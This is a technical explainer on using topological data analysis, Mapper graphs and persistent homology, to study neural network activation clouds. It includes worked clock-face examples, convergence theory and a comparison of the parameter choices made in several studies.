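# Mapper graphs and persistent homology of neural network activations

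## Activations as points in a high-dimensional space

Researchers examine trained neural networks with Mapper and persistent homology, two methods from topological data analysis, which studies the shape of data sets. Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers for every input, and a layer's lists for many inputs form a cloud of points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nobody can look at such a cloud directly, so researchers usually flatten it into a two-dimensional picture. Mapper instead turns the cloud into a graph of overlapping clusters, while persistent homology records its pieces and holes over all distance scales.

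### One vector per image, patch or token

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. In the simplest kind, layer $l$ multiplies the list from the layer before it by a matrix of learned weights $W$, adds a learned offset $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ to every entry:

$$a^{(l)} = \varphi\left(W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

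Each entry of $a^{(l)}$ is the activation of one unit (or neuron), and the whole list is the layer's activation vector for that input. If the layer has 512 units, the vector's entries are the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. The distance between the points for two inputs roughly measures how differently the layer responds to those inputs. The points from many inputs make up the point cloud.

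A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image classifiers in the 2010s, applies the same units at every position of a grid over the image. Its output is a block with a height, a width and one channel per unit. The channel values at a single position form an activation vector, which corresponds to the patch of the image that influences that position. One image therefore yields many vectors, and the analyst has to decide what counts as a point.

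In an early study, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis*, Goldfarb (2018) represented each image as a single point, using all of its activations from the thirteenth convolutional layer of VGG16, an image classifier from Oxford, together with the values from a later layer. The thirteenth layer has a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels, or 100,352 numbers per image, so his 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs became 5,000 points in more than 100,000 dimensions.

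For *TopoAct* (2019), Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues ran 300 images from each of 1,000 classes through InceptionV1, the classifier that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2014. Layer 4a has 512 units and a 14 × 14 grid of positions, so each image produces 196 vectors of 512 numbers. The team kept one vector per image, chosen at random from the positions not on the border. This gave them 300,000 points in 512 dimensions, or about 154 million numbers. Keeping every position would have given them 58.8 million points.

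Because positions are drawn at random, a point labeled "horse" in a picture of these clouds may come from a patch of grass. Purvine and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, compared several ways of building the cloud. Besides random draws, they tried keeping all positions and choosing the positions whose patches hold the most foreground or the most background, according to the survey by Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*.

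In a language model, the natural unit is the token, a word or fragment of a word. Each layer gives one vector per token, and since that vector depends on the surrounding text, the same word in two sentences gives two different points. An analyst can collect tokens from thousands of texts into one large cloud, or use far fewer. *TIPS* (2026), a study of ill-posed questions put to language models, makes a separate cloud from the tokens of a single question at a single layer. A question of 40 tokens then gives 40 points, compared with Rathore's 300,000, but the same mathematics applies to both clouds.

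### Three ways to flatten a cloud

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the cloud spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and plots every point by its position along the two. No other flat projection keeps more of the cloud's total variance. Projection never increases distances, so two points are at least as far apart in the original space as they are in the plot. Points that coincide in the plot may still be far apart along the other 510 directions.

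With t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), the aim is to keep neighbours together, and large distances hardly matter. For each point $x_i$ the algorithm turns distances into probabilities,

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

so that nearby points share almost all of the probability. The analyst sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and this fixes the widths $\sigma_i$. The algorithm then moves dots around the plane until a similar set of probabilities, computed from distances in the picture, matches the first set as closely as it can. The penalty for a mismatch is lopsided. Tearing true neighbours apart costs a lot, and putting unrelated points side by side costs little.

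UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, with stronger links to closer neighbours. It then arranges the points in the plane, pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked points apart. The main setting is the number of neighbours. Another, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack in the plane. UMAP preserves local connectivity, meaning which nearby points are linked. In their comparisons, Rathore and colleagues used 20 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.01 for UMAP, and a perplexity of 50 for t-SNE.

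People reading these scatter maps take a group of dots to be a cluster, white space to be a real separation, and distance on the page to be dissimilarity. In 2014, Andrej Karpathy used t-SNE to arrange images so that those with similar activation vectors sat together. The activation atlas of Carter and colleagues (2019) laid out vectors from a very large set of images with t-SNE or UMAP, divided the picture into small patches, and averaged the vectors within each patch. Rathore and colleagues object that averaging after the projection carries over its errors. The objection is mathematically fair, since neither t-SNE nor UMAP has a term in its objective that preserves loops or branches.

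### Components, loops and voids

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. The most basic is the number of connected components, or separate pieces. A lower-case "i" has two, the dot and the stem.

*Topology and Data* (Carlsson, 2009) illustrates loops with the capital letters A and B. Each letter is in one piece, but A has one loop and B has two, so bending cannot turn one into the other. Two closed paths count as the same loop if one can slide onto the other without leaving the shape, and a path that can shrink to a point does not count. A void is the equivalent of a loop one dimension up, an enclosed hollow such as the air space inside a football. The Betti numbers $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ count a shape's components, loops and voids.

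| Shape | Components ($\beta_0$) | Loops ($\beta_1$) | Voids ($\beta_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter "i" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wedding ring, as a thin circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Letter "B" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Skin of a football | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inner tube of a bicycle tyre | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The inner tube, or torus, has two loops, one running the long way round the wheel and the other round the thickness of the tube, and neither can slide onto the other.

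Carlsson argues for applying topology to data because, in many modern data sets, distances only roughly reflect similarity and coordinates have no special meaning, so it is better to study properties that do not depend on the details of either. Activation vectors fit this description. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors at the network's output, and nothing in that process makes straight-line distance at a middle layer a calibrated measure of similarity. Topological methods still depend on distances to some extent. Taken literally, a cloud of 300,000 points has 300,000 components and no loops, and it acquires a shape only once someone decides which points are close enough to join.

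### Covers and nerves

A cover is a family of sets, usually overlapping, that together contain everything. The sheets of a road atlas are a cover of a country, with each sheet repeating a strip of its neighbours. The nerve of a cover is the diagram one gets by drawing a node for every sheet and a link between two nodes whenever their sheets share some ground. (In full, three sheets with common ground also give a filled triangle, and so on up; for a graph, the links are enough.)

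Suppose three map sheets cover a ring road, each showing a little more than a third of it. Each sheet overlaps the other two, but no spot lies on all three, so the nerve is an empty triangle, which has one loop, like the road. If two sheets cover the road instead, each showing a little more than half, they overlap at both ends, but the nerve has only one link between its two nodes and therefore no loop.

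The nerve theorem explains the difference. The nerve has the same components, loops and voids as the original shape if every set in the cover, and every non-empty overlap, is a single piece that can shrink to a point. The two-sheet atlas does not meet this condition because its overlap is two separate bits of road.

Mapper depends on splitting the sets of a cover into their connected pieces before drawing the nerve, which recovers structure that the cover alone would hide. Carlsson covers a circle with the upper half, the lower half, and a third set that contains everything except the topmost and bottommost points. The two halves do not touch each other, so the nerve is a chain of three nodes with no loop. But the third set consists of two separate arcs, one on the left and one on the right. Giving each arc its own node turns the nerve into a square, which restores the loop.

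### The Reeb graph of a torus

Suppose the inner tube stands upright, as it would on a bicycle, and we slice it horizontally at every height. The lowest slice is a point, which widens into a closed curve as the height increases. Where the central hole begins, the curve pinches and splits into two, one on each side of the hole. The two curves merge again at the top of the hole, and the resulting curve shrinks to a point at the top of the tube.

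If we replace each closed curve with a dot and keep the dots in order of height, we get a stem that forks in two, closes up again and ends in another stem. This is the Reeb graph of the height function. Formally, for a function $f$ on a space, two points of the space go to the same point of the graph if $f$ has the same value at both and they lie in the same connected component of the slice at that value. The Duke University course notes *Reeb Graphs* explain how to count the graph's nodes, edges and loops. The lowest and highest points of the tube give nodes with one edge, and the two saddles, where the curve splits and merges, give nodes with three. With four nodes and four edges, the graph has $1 + 4 - 4 = 1$ loop.

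The torus has two loops, but the graph keeps only one. It loses the void and the loop around the thickness of the tube, which each slice collapses to a dot. In general, as the notes show, a Reeb graph keeps the number of components and can lose loops but never invent them. Its branches depend on the height function as well as on the shape. If the tube lies flat on the table, every slice between the bottom and the top is a pair of concentric circles, and the Reeb graph is a loop without stems.

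Mapper adapts the Reeb graph to a finite set of points, which has no continuous slices. It groups the points by overlapping ranges of a chosen function, called the lens, and uses clusters within each range in place of connected components. For activation vectors, the lens is often the vector's length. Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, call the result "a pixelized version of the Reeb graph". Some features of the Reeb graph survive and others are lost, depending on where the boundaries of the ranges lie.

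### Two questions, and who first asked them of networks

Mapper is used to study how groups of activations connect. For example, the vectors for dogs may blend gradually into those for foxes, or the cloud may fork from a shared region into two branches that never rejoin. A list of clusters cannot distinguish these cases because it leaves out the links between clusters.

The number of holes found in a set of points depends on the distance within which points are joined, as an example of Carlsson's shows. He joins points scattered around a circle that lie within a chosen distance of each other, which produces three loops, the real one and two small accidental gaps. A larger distance closes both gaps but opens a new one elsewhere, so the count is two. Both counts are wrong, and there is no obvious way to pick a distance that gives the right one, but only the big loop is present at both distances.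 Persistent homology extends this comparison across scales by tracking every component, loop and void from the scale at which it appears to the scale at which it disappears.

The mathematics is much older than its application to neural networks. Pavel Alexandrov introduced nerves in the 1920s, Georges Reeb published the graphs now named after him in 1946, and persistent homology took its present form around 2000. *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Memoli and Carlsson, 2007) introduced Mapper as a general tool that works with any clustering algorithm. Its early successes were in other fields. Carrière and Oudot mention a new subgroup of breast cancers and a new classification of basketball positions. The company Ayasdi also built a commercial product around the method.

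Goldfarb's 2018 cat and dog example, analysed with Ayasdi's software, was among the first uses of Mapper on activations. In 2019 Carlsson and Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson applied Mapper to the learned weights of image classifiers, where each point is a filter and no input images are used. TopoAct, an interactive browser for Mapper graphs of activations, appeared the same year, and in 2022 Purvine and colleagues applied both Mapper and persistent homology to image classifiers. By the end of 2023, the survey by Ballester and colleagues included more work on the internal values of networks (weights and activations together) than on any other use of topology in network analysis. Language models have since become a separate subject of study. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), for example, follows the components and loops in clouds of token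 vectors.

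## How a Mapper graph is built

Mapper starts from a point cloud $X$, a way of measuring distance between points, and a lens $f$ that gives each point a single number. The lens values occupy some range $f(X)$ on the number line. The analyst covers this range with $n$ intervals $V_1, \dots, V_n$, usually of equal length, so that each one shares a fraction $p$ of its length with the next. If the range has length $L$, each interval has length

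$$\ell = \frac{L}{n-(n-1)p}$$

Each interval $V_j$ defines a slab of the cloud, the preimage $f^{-1}(V_j)$, which contains every point whose lens value lies in $V_j$. A point whose value falls in an overlap belongs to two slabs, and no point belongs to three as long as $p$ is below one half.

A clustering algorithm then splits each slab into clusters $C_{j,1}, \dots, C_{j,k_j}$. Mapper draws one node per cluster and joins two nodes with an edge when their clusters have at least one point in common:

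$$C_{j,a} \cap C_{j+1,b} \neq \varnothing$$

Clusters from the same slab never share a point, so every edge runs between neighbouring intervals.

Mapper clusters the points in each slab by their distances in the original space. For activation vectors with 512 entries, these distances use all 512, and the lens only determines which points go into the same slab. Two vectors of equal norm that point in opposite directions have the same lens value, but they go into different clusters unless a chain of closely spaced points connects them. A scatter map has no clustering step to separate points that coincide in the plane.

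Rathore and colleagues use the length of the activation vector as their lens. Outside neural networks, the most common lenses are PCA coordinates and eccentricity, according to *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper* (Carrière, Michel and Oudot, 2017). Eccentricity is the distance from a point to the farthest other point in the cloud.

Rathore's team clusters the points with DBSCAN, which has two settings, a distance $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many points within $\varepsilon$ is a core point. DBSCAN puts core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other into one cluster, together with their neighbours, and sets aside all other points as outliers, so the graph can omit part of the cloud. A simpler rule joins any two points closer than a fixed distance and treats each connected group as a cluster.

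### Twelve points on a circle

The 12 hour marks on a clock face of radius 1 form a point cloud small enough to work through by hand. Neighbouring marks are $2\sin 15^\circ \approx 0.52$ apart. The lens is height above the centre, which is 1 for the 12, about 0.87 for the 11 and the 1, 0.5 for the 10 and the 2, and 0 for the 9 and the 3. Marks in the lower half have the corresponding negative values. Three overlapping intervals and a joining distance of 0.6 give the following slabs and clusters.

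| Interval | Hour marks in the slab | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 1] | 10, 11, 12, 1, 2 | {10, 11, 12, 1, 2} |
| [−0.6, 0.6] | 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 | {2, 3, 4} and {8, 9, 10} |
| [−1, −0.2] | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | {4, 5, 6, 7, 8} |

The top cluster shares the 2 with the right-hand cluster and the 10 with the left-hand cluster. The bottom cluster shares the 4 with the right-hand cluster and the 8 with the left-hand cluster. These overlaps give four edges that join the four nodes in a ring, so the graph has one loop, like the circle. The loop appears because the middle slab splits into two clusters. Clustering the whole clock face at once would have put all twelve marks into a single group.

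If the joining distance rises to 1.8, those two pieces merge, because the 2 and the 10 are 1.73 apart in a straight line across the clock face. The graph loses its loop and becomes a path of three nodes for the top, middle and bottom. The middle cluster still shares two marks with the top one, on opposite sides of the clock, but Mapper draws a single edge between two clusters however many points they share.

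At a joining distance of 0.5, no two marks are close enough to join, so each mark forms its own cluster in every slab that contains it. The slabs hold 5, 6 and 5 marks, so the graph has 16 nodes. Marks 2, 4, 8 and 10 each appear in two slabs and produce two nodes joined by an edge. The other eight marks each produce one isolated node, so the graph is in 12 pieces. DBSCAN, if set to require at least two points for a cluster, would discard all twelve marks and return an empty graph.

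Removing the overlap between the intervals removes the graph's edges. With the intervals [−1, −0.4), [−0.4, 0.4] and (0.4, 1] and the original joining distance of 0.6, there are again four clusters, but no mark belongs to two of them.

| Joining distance | Overlap | Nodes | Edges | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | yes | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.8 | yes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | yes | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
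| 0.6 | no | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

On this very clean cloud, any joining distance between about 0.52 and 1.73 gives the same ring. Persistent homology measures ranges of this kind directly. The overlap is easy to get wrong because it must contain some of the points. A middle interval of [−0.45, 0.45] would overlap each of its neighbours by 0.25, but no hour mark has a height between 0.2 and 0.45, so the graph would again have no edges. Dłotko (2019), in *Ball mapper*, gives a similar example with points spread along a line. His lens jumps from 0 to 1 over a stretch that contains only one point, and the Mapper graph falls into three pieces although the points themselves have no large gap.

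### The nerve theorem and its condition

A Mapper graph comes from the nerve of a cover, so it is only sure to keep the shape of the data if the cover meets the condition of the nerve theorem, which is that every set and every non-empty overlap can shrink to a point. Jean Leray, Karol Borsuk and André Weil published early versions of the theorem between 1945 and 1952. Bauer, Kerber and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View on the Functorial Nerve Theorem and its Variations*, add that the space and the cover must also meet technical "tameness" requirements. When these conditions hold, the space is homotopy equivalent to the nerve, which means that one can deform each into the other. Finitely many closed convex sets in Euclidean space always meet the conditions, because any intersection of convex sets is convex.

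The first clock graph meets the theorem's condition if each cluster represents an arc of the circle. All four arcs can shrink to a point, and so can the four short arcs where they overlap. At a joining distance of 1.8, the middle cluster represents two separate arcs. This violates the condition, and the nerve loses the loop.

Nobody can check the theorem's condition for activation vectors. A cluster of 50 vectors is only 50 separate points, so the theorem could apply only to the regions of activation space that the vectors come from, and those regions are unknown. Clustering at best makes it plausible that each region is in one piece. It does not detect holes inside a cluster or show whether two clusters overlap in one place or several.

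Even perfect sampling would not always help. Most horizontal slabs of the upright inner tube are bands, which cannot shrink to a point, so Mapper loses the same loop as the Reeb graph no matter how many points are sampled. In *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper*, Bulauan and Manzanares (2026) do not use the theorem as a guarantee for their variant of Mapper, and they call the graph a descriptive summary of which sets overlap. It is sensible to treat Mapper graphs of activations the same way.

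### In what sense Mapper converges to the Reeb graph

The more modest target for Mapper is the Reeb graph of the lens, which already leaves out part of the shape. In *Convergence between Categorical Representations of Reeb Space and Mapper*, Munch and Wang (2015) proved convergence for the ideal case, where the whole continuous shape is known and exact connected components replace clusters.

Their result uses the interleaving distance. For an interval $I$ of heights, let $F(I)$ be the set of connected pieces of one shape between those heights, and $G(I)$ the same for another shape. Let $I^{\varepsilon}$ be the interval widened by $\varepsilon$ at both ends. The two are $\varepsilon$-interleaved if there are maps $F(I) \to G(I^{\varepsilon})$ and $G(I) \to F(I^{\varepsilon})$, consistent across all intervals, such that going over and back takes each piece to the piece that contains it in the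 interval widened by $2\varepsilon$. The interleaving distance $d_I$ is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which this works (strictly, the infimum). Munch and Wang show that

$$d_I(\text{Reeb graph}, \text{Mapper}) \le \text{length of the longest interval}$$

so the distance goes to zero as the intervals get shorter.

A finite cloud needs more assumptions. Carrière, Michel and Oudot study the version of Mapper that joins points within a distance $\delta$, with intervals of length $r$ and an overlap fraction $g$ (the $p$ above). They require three things:

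- $\delta$ is at most a quarter of the shape's reach and of its convexity radius, two measures of how sharply it bends or comes close to itself.
- The lens values of any two joined points differ by less than $gr$, the length of an overlap.
- Every part of the shape lies within $\delta/4$ of a sampled point.

Under these conditions, the error is at most $r + 2\omega(\delta)$, where $\omega(\delta)$ bounds how much the lens can change over a distance $\delta$. The error is a bottleneck distance, which compares the two graphs' pieces, branches and loops by the range of heights each one spans. Deleting a feature counts as an error of half its span.

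The clock face meets none of the three conditions. Its joining distance of 0.6 exceeds 0.25, a quarter of the circle's reach. The 2 and the 3 differ in height by 0.5, which is more than the overlap length of 0.4. Halfway between two marks, the circle is 0.26 from the nearest one, and the limit is 0.15. Mapper finds the ring anyway, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With 51 evenly spaced points and a joining distance of 0.25, all three would hold for the same overlaps, and the bound would be $1.2 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1.7$. Deleting the circle's loop makes a difference of only 1, which is within that bound, so the theorem would still not rule out a graph without a loop. Ruling one out would take shorter intervals, which need more points.

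Carrière and colleagues also work out how quickly the error shrinks as the number of points $N$ grows, if the analyst reduces $\delta$ and $r$ in step. For lenses that never change faster than distance does, such as PCA coordinates or vector length, the expected error falls roughly as

$$\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is approximately the intrinsic dimension of the data, and no other method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Leaving the logarithm aside, halving the error takes $2^b$ times as many points. For a surface that is four times as many, and for a ten-dimensional cloud about a thousand times.

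Shortening the intervals without adding points can make the graph worse. In *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) ran Mapper on about 2,100 points from a rolled-up sheet with a hole cut in it. The Reeb graph of their height lens has one loop. The Mapper graph also had one loop with 6 or 12 intervals, but it had 26 loops with 24 intervals and 18 loops with 40. Thin slabs of a sparse cloud break into fragments, and fragments in neighbouring slabs can link up in rings around patches that happen to contain no points.

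Two graphs can differ even when their bottleneck distance is zero, because the inventory does not record where each branch attaches. *Building confidence regions for Reeb graphs using the interleaving distance* (Pegoraro, Conforti and Carrière, 2026) shows two different Reeb graphs with identical inventories. Two Reeb graphs with an interleaving distance of zero must be identical, so the paper bases its statistics on that distance instead.

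Their method connects nearby points into a network, interpolates the lens along its links and takes the Reeb graph of the result. They calculate a confidence region for this Reeb graph and only then coarsen it into a Mapper graph for viewing, which adds an error of at most the length of the longest interval. This is a better starting point than the Mapper graph alone for claiming that a loop in a set of activations is real, although it still assumes that the shape underlying the data is well-behaved.

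### Reading a drawn graph

Each node stands for a set of points, and its size in the drawing usually shows how many. The numbers of points in the nodes add up to more than the number in the cloud, because points in the overlaps count twice. The four clock nodes hold 5, 3, 3 and 5 marks, 16 in total for a cloud of 12. Points in the same cluster can be far apart. The 2 and the 10 are 1.73 apart but share the top node because the marks between them form a chain.

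A node's colour usually shows either the average of some quantity over its points, such as the lens value, or their most common class. Averages work for quantities that change gradually across the cloud, but they can mislead for class labels. If cats are 0, foxes 1 and dogs 2, a node that is half cats and half dogs gets the same colour as a node full of foxes. Bulauan and Manzanares recommend a majority vote for labels. The result doesn't show how close the vote was, so studies of classifiers also report purity.

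An edge means that two clusters have points in common. The R package mappeR, from uiowa-applied-topology, weights each edge by the number of shared points divided by the number of points in either cluster, so an edge based on one shared vector looks different from one based on hundreds. Points can be close together even if no edge connects their nodes. In the clock graph without overlap, for example, the 2 and the 3 are in unconnected nodes although they are neighbours on the face.

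Unlike in a scatter map, a node's position on the screen carries no information. A layout program places the nodes so that the edges are short and easy to follow, and another run may rotate the picture, bend a branch the other way or swap two separate pieces. In one figure, Munch and Wang draw the Mapper complex beside the original shape and note that the complex has no geometric embedding. Two nodes that sit close together without an edge between them have no recorded connection, and edges that cross in the drawing do not meet. The number of nodes in a branch mostly reflects how many intervals the branch passes through, so doubling $n$ can roughly double it without any change in the data.

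The informative part of the drawing is therefore its pattern of connections. Every edge leads to a neighbouring interval, so a path moves through the lens values one step at a time. A fork means that a group of points at one lens value continues as two separate groups at the next.

### Ball Mapper

The lens, the intervals and the clustering algorithm produce a family of overlapping sets of points. Ball Mapper, which Dłotko introduced in 2019, builds such a family from balls of a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, its only numerical setting. The algorithm goes through the points in order and makes the first one the centre of a ball, which covers every point within $\varepsilon$. The next point that no ball covers becomes the centre of another ball, and so on until every point is covered. Each ball is a node, and two nodes have an edge if their balls share a data point.

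With a radius of 0.6 on the clock face, each ball contains one hour mark and its two neighbours. If the algorithm goes through the marks clockwise from 12, it picks 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 as centres. Neighbouring balls share the odd hours, so the graph is a ring of six nodes. If the same points are listed with 12, 3, 6 and 9 first, the algorithm picks those four as centres. With the same radius, their balls cover all twelve marks without sharing any, so the graph is four isolated nodes.

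Choosing each new centre as far as possible from the existing ones makes the result reproducible if the starting point and a rule for ties are fixed. In the clock example, however, this method selects the four unlucky centres. *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends computing the graph for a range of settings and several orderings of the data.

Ball Mapper removes the need to find a good lens. If a Y-shaped cloud sits at an angle in a high-dimensional space, many lenses will hide the fork, but Ball Mapper uses only distances and can find it from any angle. Dłotko also tried it on 72 photographs of a cat figurine, taken from different angles around it. Each photograph has 128 × 128 pixels, so it is a point in 16,384 dimensions, and the resulting graph was a ring. Nodes are also more compact than in ordinary Mapper, because two points in the same ball are at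 most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

Ball Mapper produces a busier graph than ordinary Mapper, and the graph does not approximate a Reeb graph. For 1,300 points on a torus, ordinary Mapper with a height lens gives one dominant loop, whereas Ball Mapper gives a mesh over the whole surface in which each node has five or six neighbours. Every small triangle in the mesh is a cycle. Sen and colleagues counted about 455 cycles on the rolled-up sheet with one hole, so the raw number of cycles in a Ball Mapper graph gives almost no information about the loops in the data.

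The Ball Mapper graph was also more sensitive to noise. Raising the noise level from 0.02 to 0.05 changed its cycle count by about 12, compared with less than 1 for ordinary Mapper. Dłotko, who introduced Ball Mapper, suggests using the two methods side by side.

### Running cost and software

Computing the lens is usually fast, and most of the running time is spent computing the distances needed for clustering. The version of Mapper with statistical guarantees takes the full table of pairwise distances. For the 300,000 vectors that Rathore's team took from each layer, that is 45 billion distances, or 180 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ordinary Mapper needs distances only within each slab. Dividing the vectors equally among ten slabs would reduce the count to about 4.5 billion, plus more for the overlaps. Clustering software with a good search index can often skip many of those.

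Ball Mapper compares every point with every centre, so its running time is the number of points times the number of balls times the time to compute one distance. With 1,000 balls, a cloud of 300,000 points requires 300 million distance computations. A very small radius makes almost every point a centre, and the running time then grows with the square of the number of points.

Approximate search is meant to save time, but it can miss points that belong in a ball. If it misses the only point two balls share, the edge between them disappears. Bulauan and Manzanares found that edges with several shared points were much more robust. They also found that, at 20,000 points, the approximate indexes were no faster than an exhaustive search with FAISS, Facebook's library for comparing vectors.

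Mapper was originally the patented core of Ayasdi's commercial software, but free implementations are now easy to find. KeplerMapper is a widely used Python package. In giotto-tda's *Getting started with Mapper*, the user picks a lens (PCA and density are suggested), a cover and a scikit-learn clustering algorithm, each of which can be swapped for another. mappeR is an R package, and pyBallMapper builds Ball Mapper graphs in Python.

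## How far the graph depends on the analyst's choices

An analyst drawing a Mapper graph of activations has to decide which vectors to collect, which lens to sort them by, how many intervals to use, how much the intervals overlap, and how close two vectors must be to share a cluster. Three studies made these decisions differently. Rathore and colleagues drew most of their graphs for InceptionV1. Purvine and colleagues worked mainly with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, studied RoBERTa-Large, a language model they trained further to recognise offensive tweets.

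| Choice | Rathore and colleagues | Purvine and colleagues | Rair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 300,000 vectors, one random position per image | 50,000 vectors, one per image, or several or all positions | 856 to 1,292 tweets, one last-layer vector each |
| Lens | Vector length | Vector length | Six lenses, two of them random projections |
| Intervals | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Overlap | 20, 30 or 50% | 25% | 30% |
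| Clustering | DBSCAN, minimum 5 points | DBSCAN, minimum 5 points | HDBSCAN with cosine distance, minimum cluster of 2 |
| Joining distance | 1,000 for every layer, or 260 to 1,750 depending on the layer | 2.50 to 12.41, depending on the layer and the sampling | None to set |

HDBSCAN is a variant of DBSCAN that adapts to the local density of the points and so needs no joining distance.

The settings also vary within a single study. Rathore's team illustrates two forks from the same layer of ResNet-18 and the same data set, one with 40 intervals and 20% overlap and the other with 100 intervals and 40% overlap. The paper doesn't show either fork at the other's settings.

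### Which vectors enter the cloud

In a layer with a 14 × 14 grid, Rathore's team randomly picks one of 144 positions in each image, so a second draw would replace roughly 298,000 of the 300,000 vectors. The team did not test how much the graphs change from draw to draw and lists this as an open question.

Purvine and colleagues compared different samples. At the last convolutional layer, random draws and the full set of positions gave similar branches. One layer earlier, vectors from the foreground of the images showed clearer branches than random ones, but the joining distance also differed, at 8.50 for the foreground vectors and 4.22 for the random ones. The foreground may well be more informative, but showing this would require a run with matched distances.

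### What vector length measures

Studies of activations have favoured length as the lens, and length has a fairly clear meaning just before a classifier's output. There the network multiplies the activation vector $a$ by a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. Leaving aside constant offsets, the ratio of the probabilities of two classes is

$$\frac{P_j}{P_k} = e^{(w_j - w_k)\cdot a}$$

Doubling the length of $a$ without changing its direction squares this ratio, so 3 to 1 for "dog" over "fox" becomes 9 to 1. Rair and colleagues therefore suggest that length may reflect confidence. The link is weaker for image classifiers that average over all positions before the output, because the vector from one position is only part of that average. In a middle layer, length measures how strongly the units respond overall and has no direct link to confidence.

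Vector length is even less meaningful in RoBERTa. At the end of each layer, a normalisation step gives every vector the same length, which is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ for vectors of 1,024 numbers. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset, which creates all the differences in length.

A lens is useless if it gives nearly the same value to every point, which can easily happen when the lens is vector length and the data have many dimensions. For example, vectors of 512 independent standard normal numbers have an average length of about 22.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Rathore and colleagues found that the lengths of InceptionV1's activation vectors vary much more than those of random vectors. They suggest that this is because about a third of the entries in an activation vector are zero and because the vectors probably lie near a shape of much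 lower dimension.

### Branches that a length lens hides or creates

When the lens is vector length, each slab of the cloud is a spherical shell around the origin. If a group of vectors splits into two branches that point in different directions but have the same length, the whole fork lies in one shell. Clustering then puts it into a single node because its points form a connected chain. A ring of vectors of equal length also becomes a single node, so the graph doesn't show the loop.

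The lens can also produce a fork whose position depends on the joining distance. Two vectors of length $r$ at an angle $\theta$ are $2r\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. At an angle of 30°, they are 518 apart if their length is 1,000 and 1,035 apart if it is 2,000. If two classes lie along straight rays at this angle and the joining distance is 1,000, they therefore share nodes up to a length of about 1,930 and have separate nodes beyond it. Doubling the joining distance doubles the length at which the fork appears.

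The choice of distance matters for the most common picture in this literature, which has a centre of short vectors from mixed classes and single-class branches of longer vectors around it. With a distance that depends on vector length, a bundle of straight rays would produce the same picture, even if the angles between the classes were the same at every length. Cosine distance removes this effect because it depends only on the angle between two vectors. Rair's team uses it throughout, and Rathore's team uses it for one of its language-model graphs.

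In a third case, the points lie along a curve that doesn't fork, and the shortest vectors are in the middle. The graph then has two chains that meet at a node of short vectors. This looks like two branches growing out of a shared origin, although the curve passes the origin at some distance.

### Six lenses on the same tweets

Rair and colleagues, unusually, built the same graphs with six different lenses. Two lenses use the structure of the training data. One is the first principal component, and the other is the position along the line that joins the average offensive vector to the average inoffensive one. Two more are the vector's length and its eccentricity, defined here as its largest cosine distance to any training example. The last two project each vector onto a random direction, as a baseline. The figures below are for the 1,292 test tweets on which all five human annotators agreed.

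| Lens | Tweets missing from the graph | Connected parts with at least 90% purity |
|---|---|---|
| Line between class averages | 20.0% | 82.9% |
| First principal component | 20.3% | 89.8% |
| Eccentricity | 2.1% | 66.7% |
| Length | 9.4% | 83.3% |
| Random direction 1 | 10.5% | 95.2% |
| Random direction 2 | 7.1% | 72.7% |

The highest purity and the second-lowest both come from random directions. Since two random lenses can differ by more than 22 points, a gap of this size between the other lenses is weak evidence that one is better. The first random direction can still give a good result because Mapper clusters the points in the original space, where the extra training had already moved the two classes apart.

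The lens also affects which tweets appear in the graph. With the two lenses that follow the training data, HDBSCAN discards about a fifth of the tweets as outliers, and over a quarter of the more ambiguous ones. Rair's team considers these losses moderate, but because of them the purity figures for different lenses are computed on different sets of tweets, and the discarded tweets may be the hardest to classify.

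As a further check, the team tried five lenses with two coordinates each, using 20 intervals per coordinate and 20% overlap, and found the same general trends. But two of the five have identical numbers in every column, so the check covers at most four different lenses.

### Intervals and overlap

Rair's team also varied the cover, using one random lens. With 10 or 20 intervals, the graph merged regions that were separate at finer settings, and with 80 or 90 it broke into many isolated nodes. An overlap of 10 or 20% also left many small pieces. Above 50%, the number of edges grew quickly, and at 80 or 90% the graph filled with fan-like bundles that reflect repeated points. The team chose 40 intervals and 30% overlap after looking at the graphs.

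A handful of tweets can determine whether two nodes in these graphs are joined by an edge. If the 1,292 tweets were spread evenly over the lens values, each slab would hold about 42 of them and each overlap about ten. For the 856 most ambiguous tweets, the figures would be about 28 and six.

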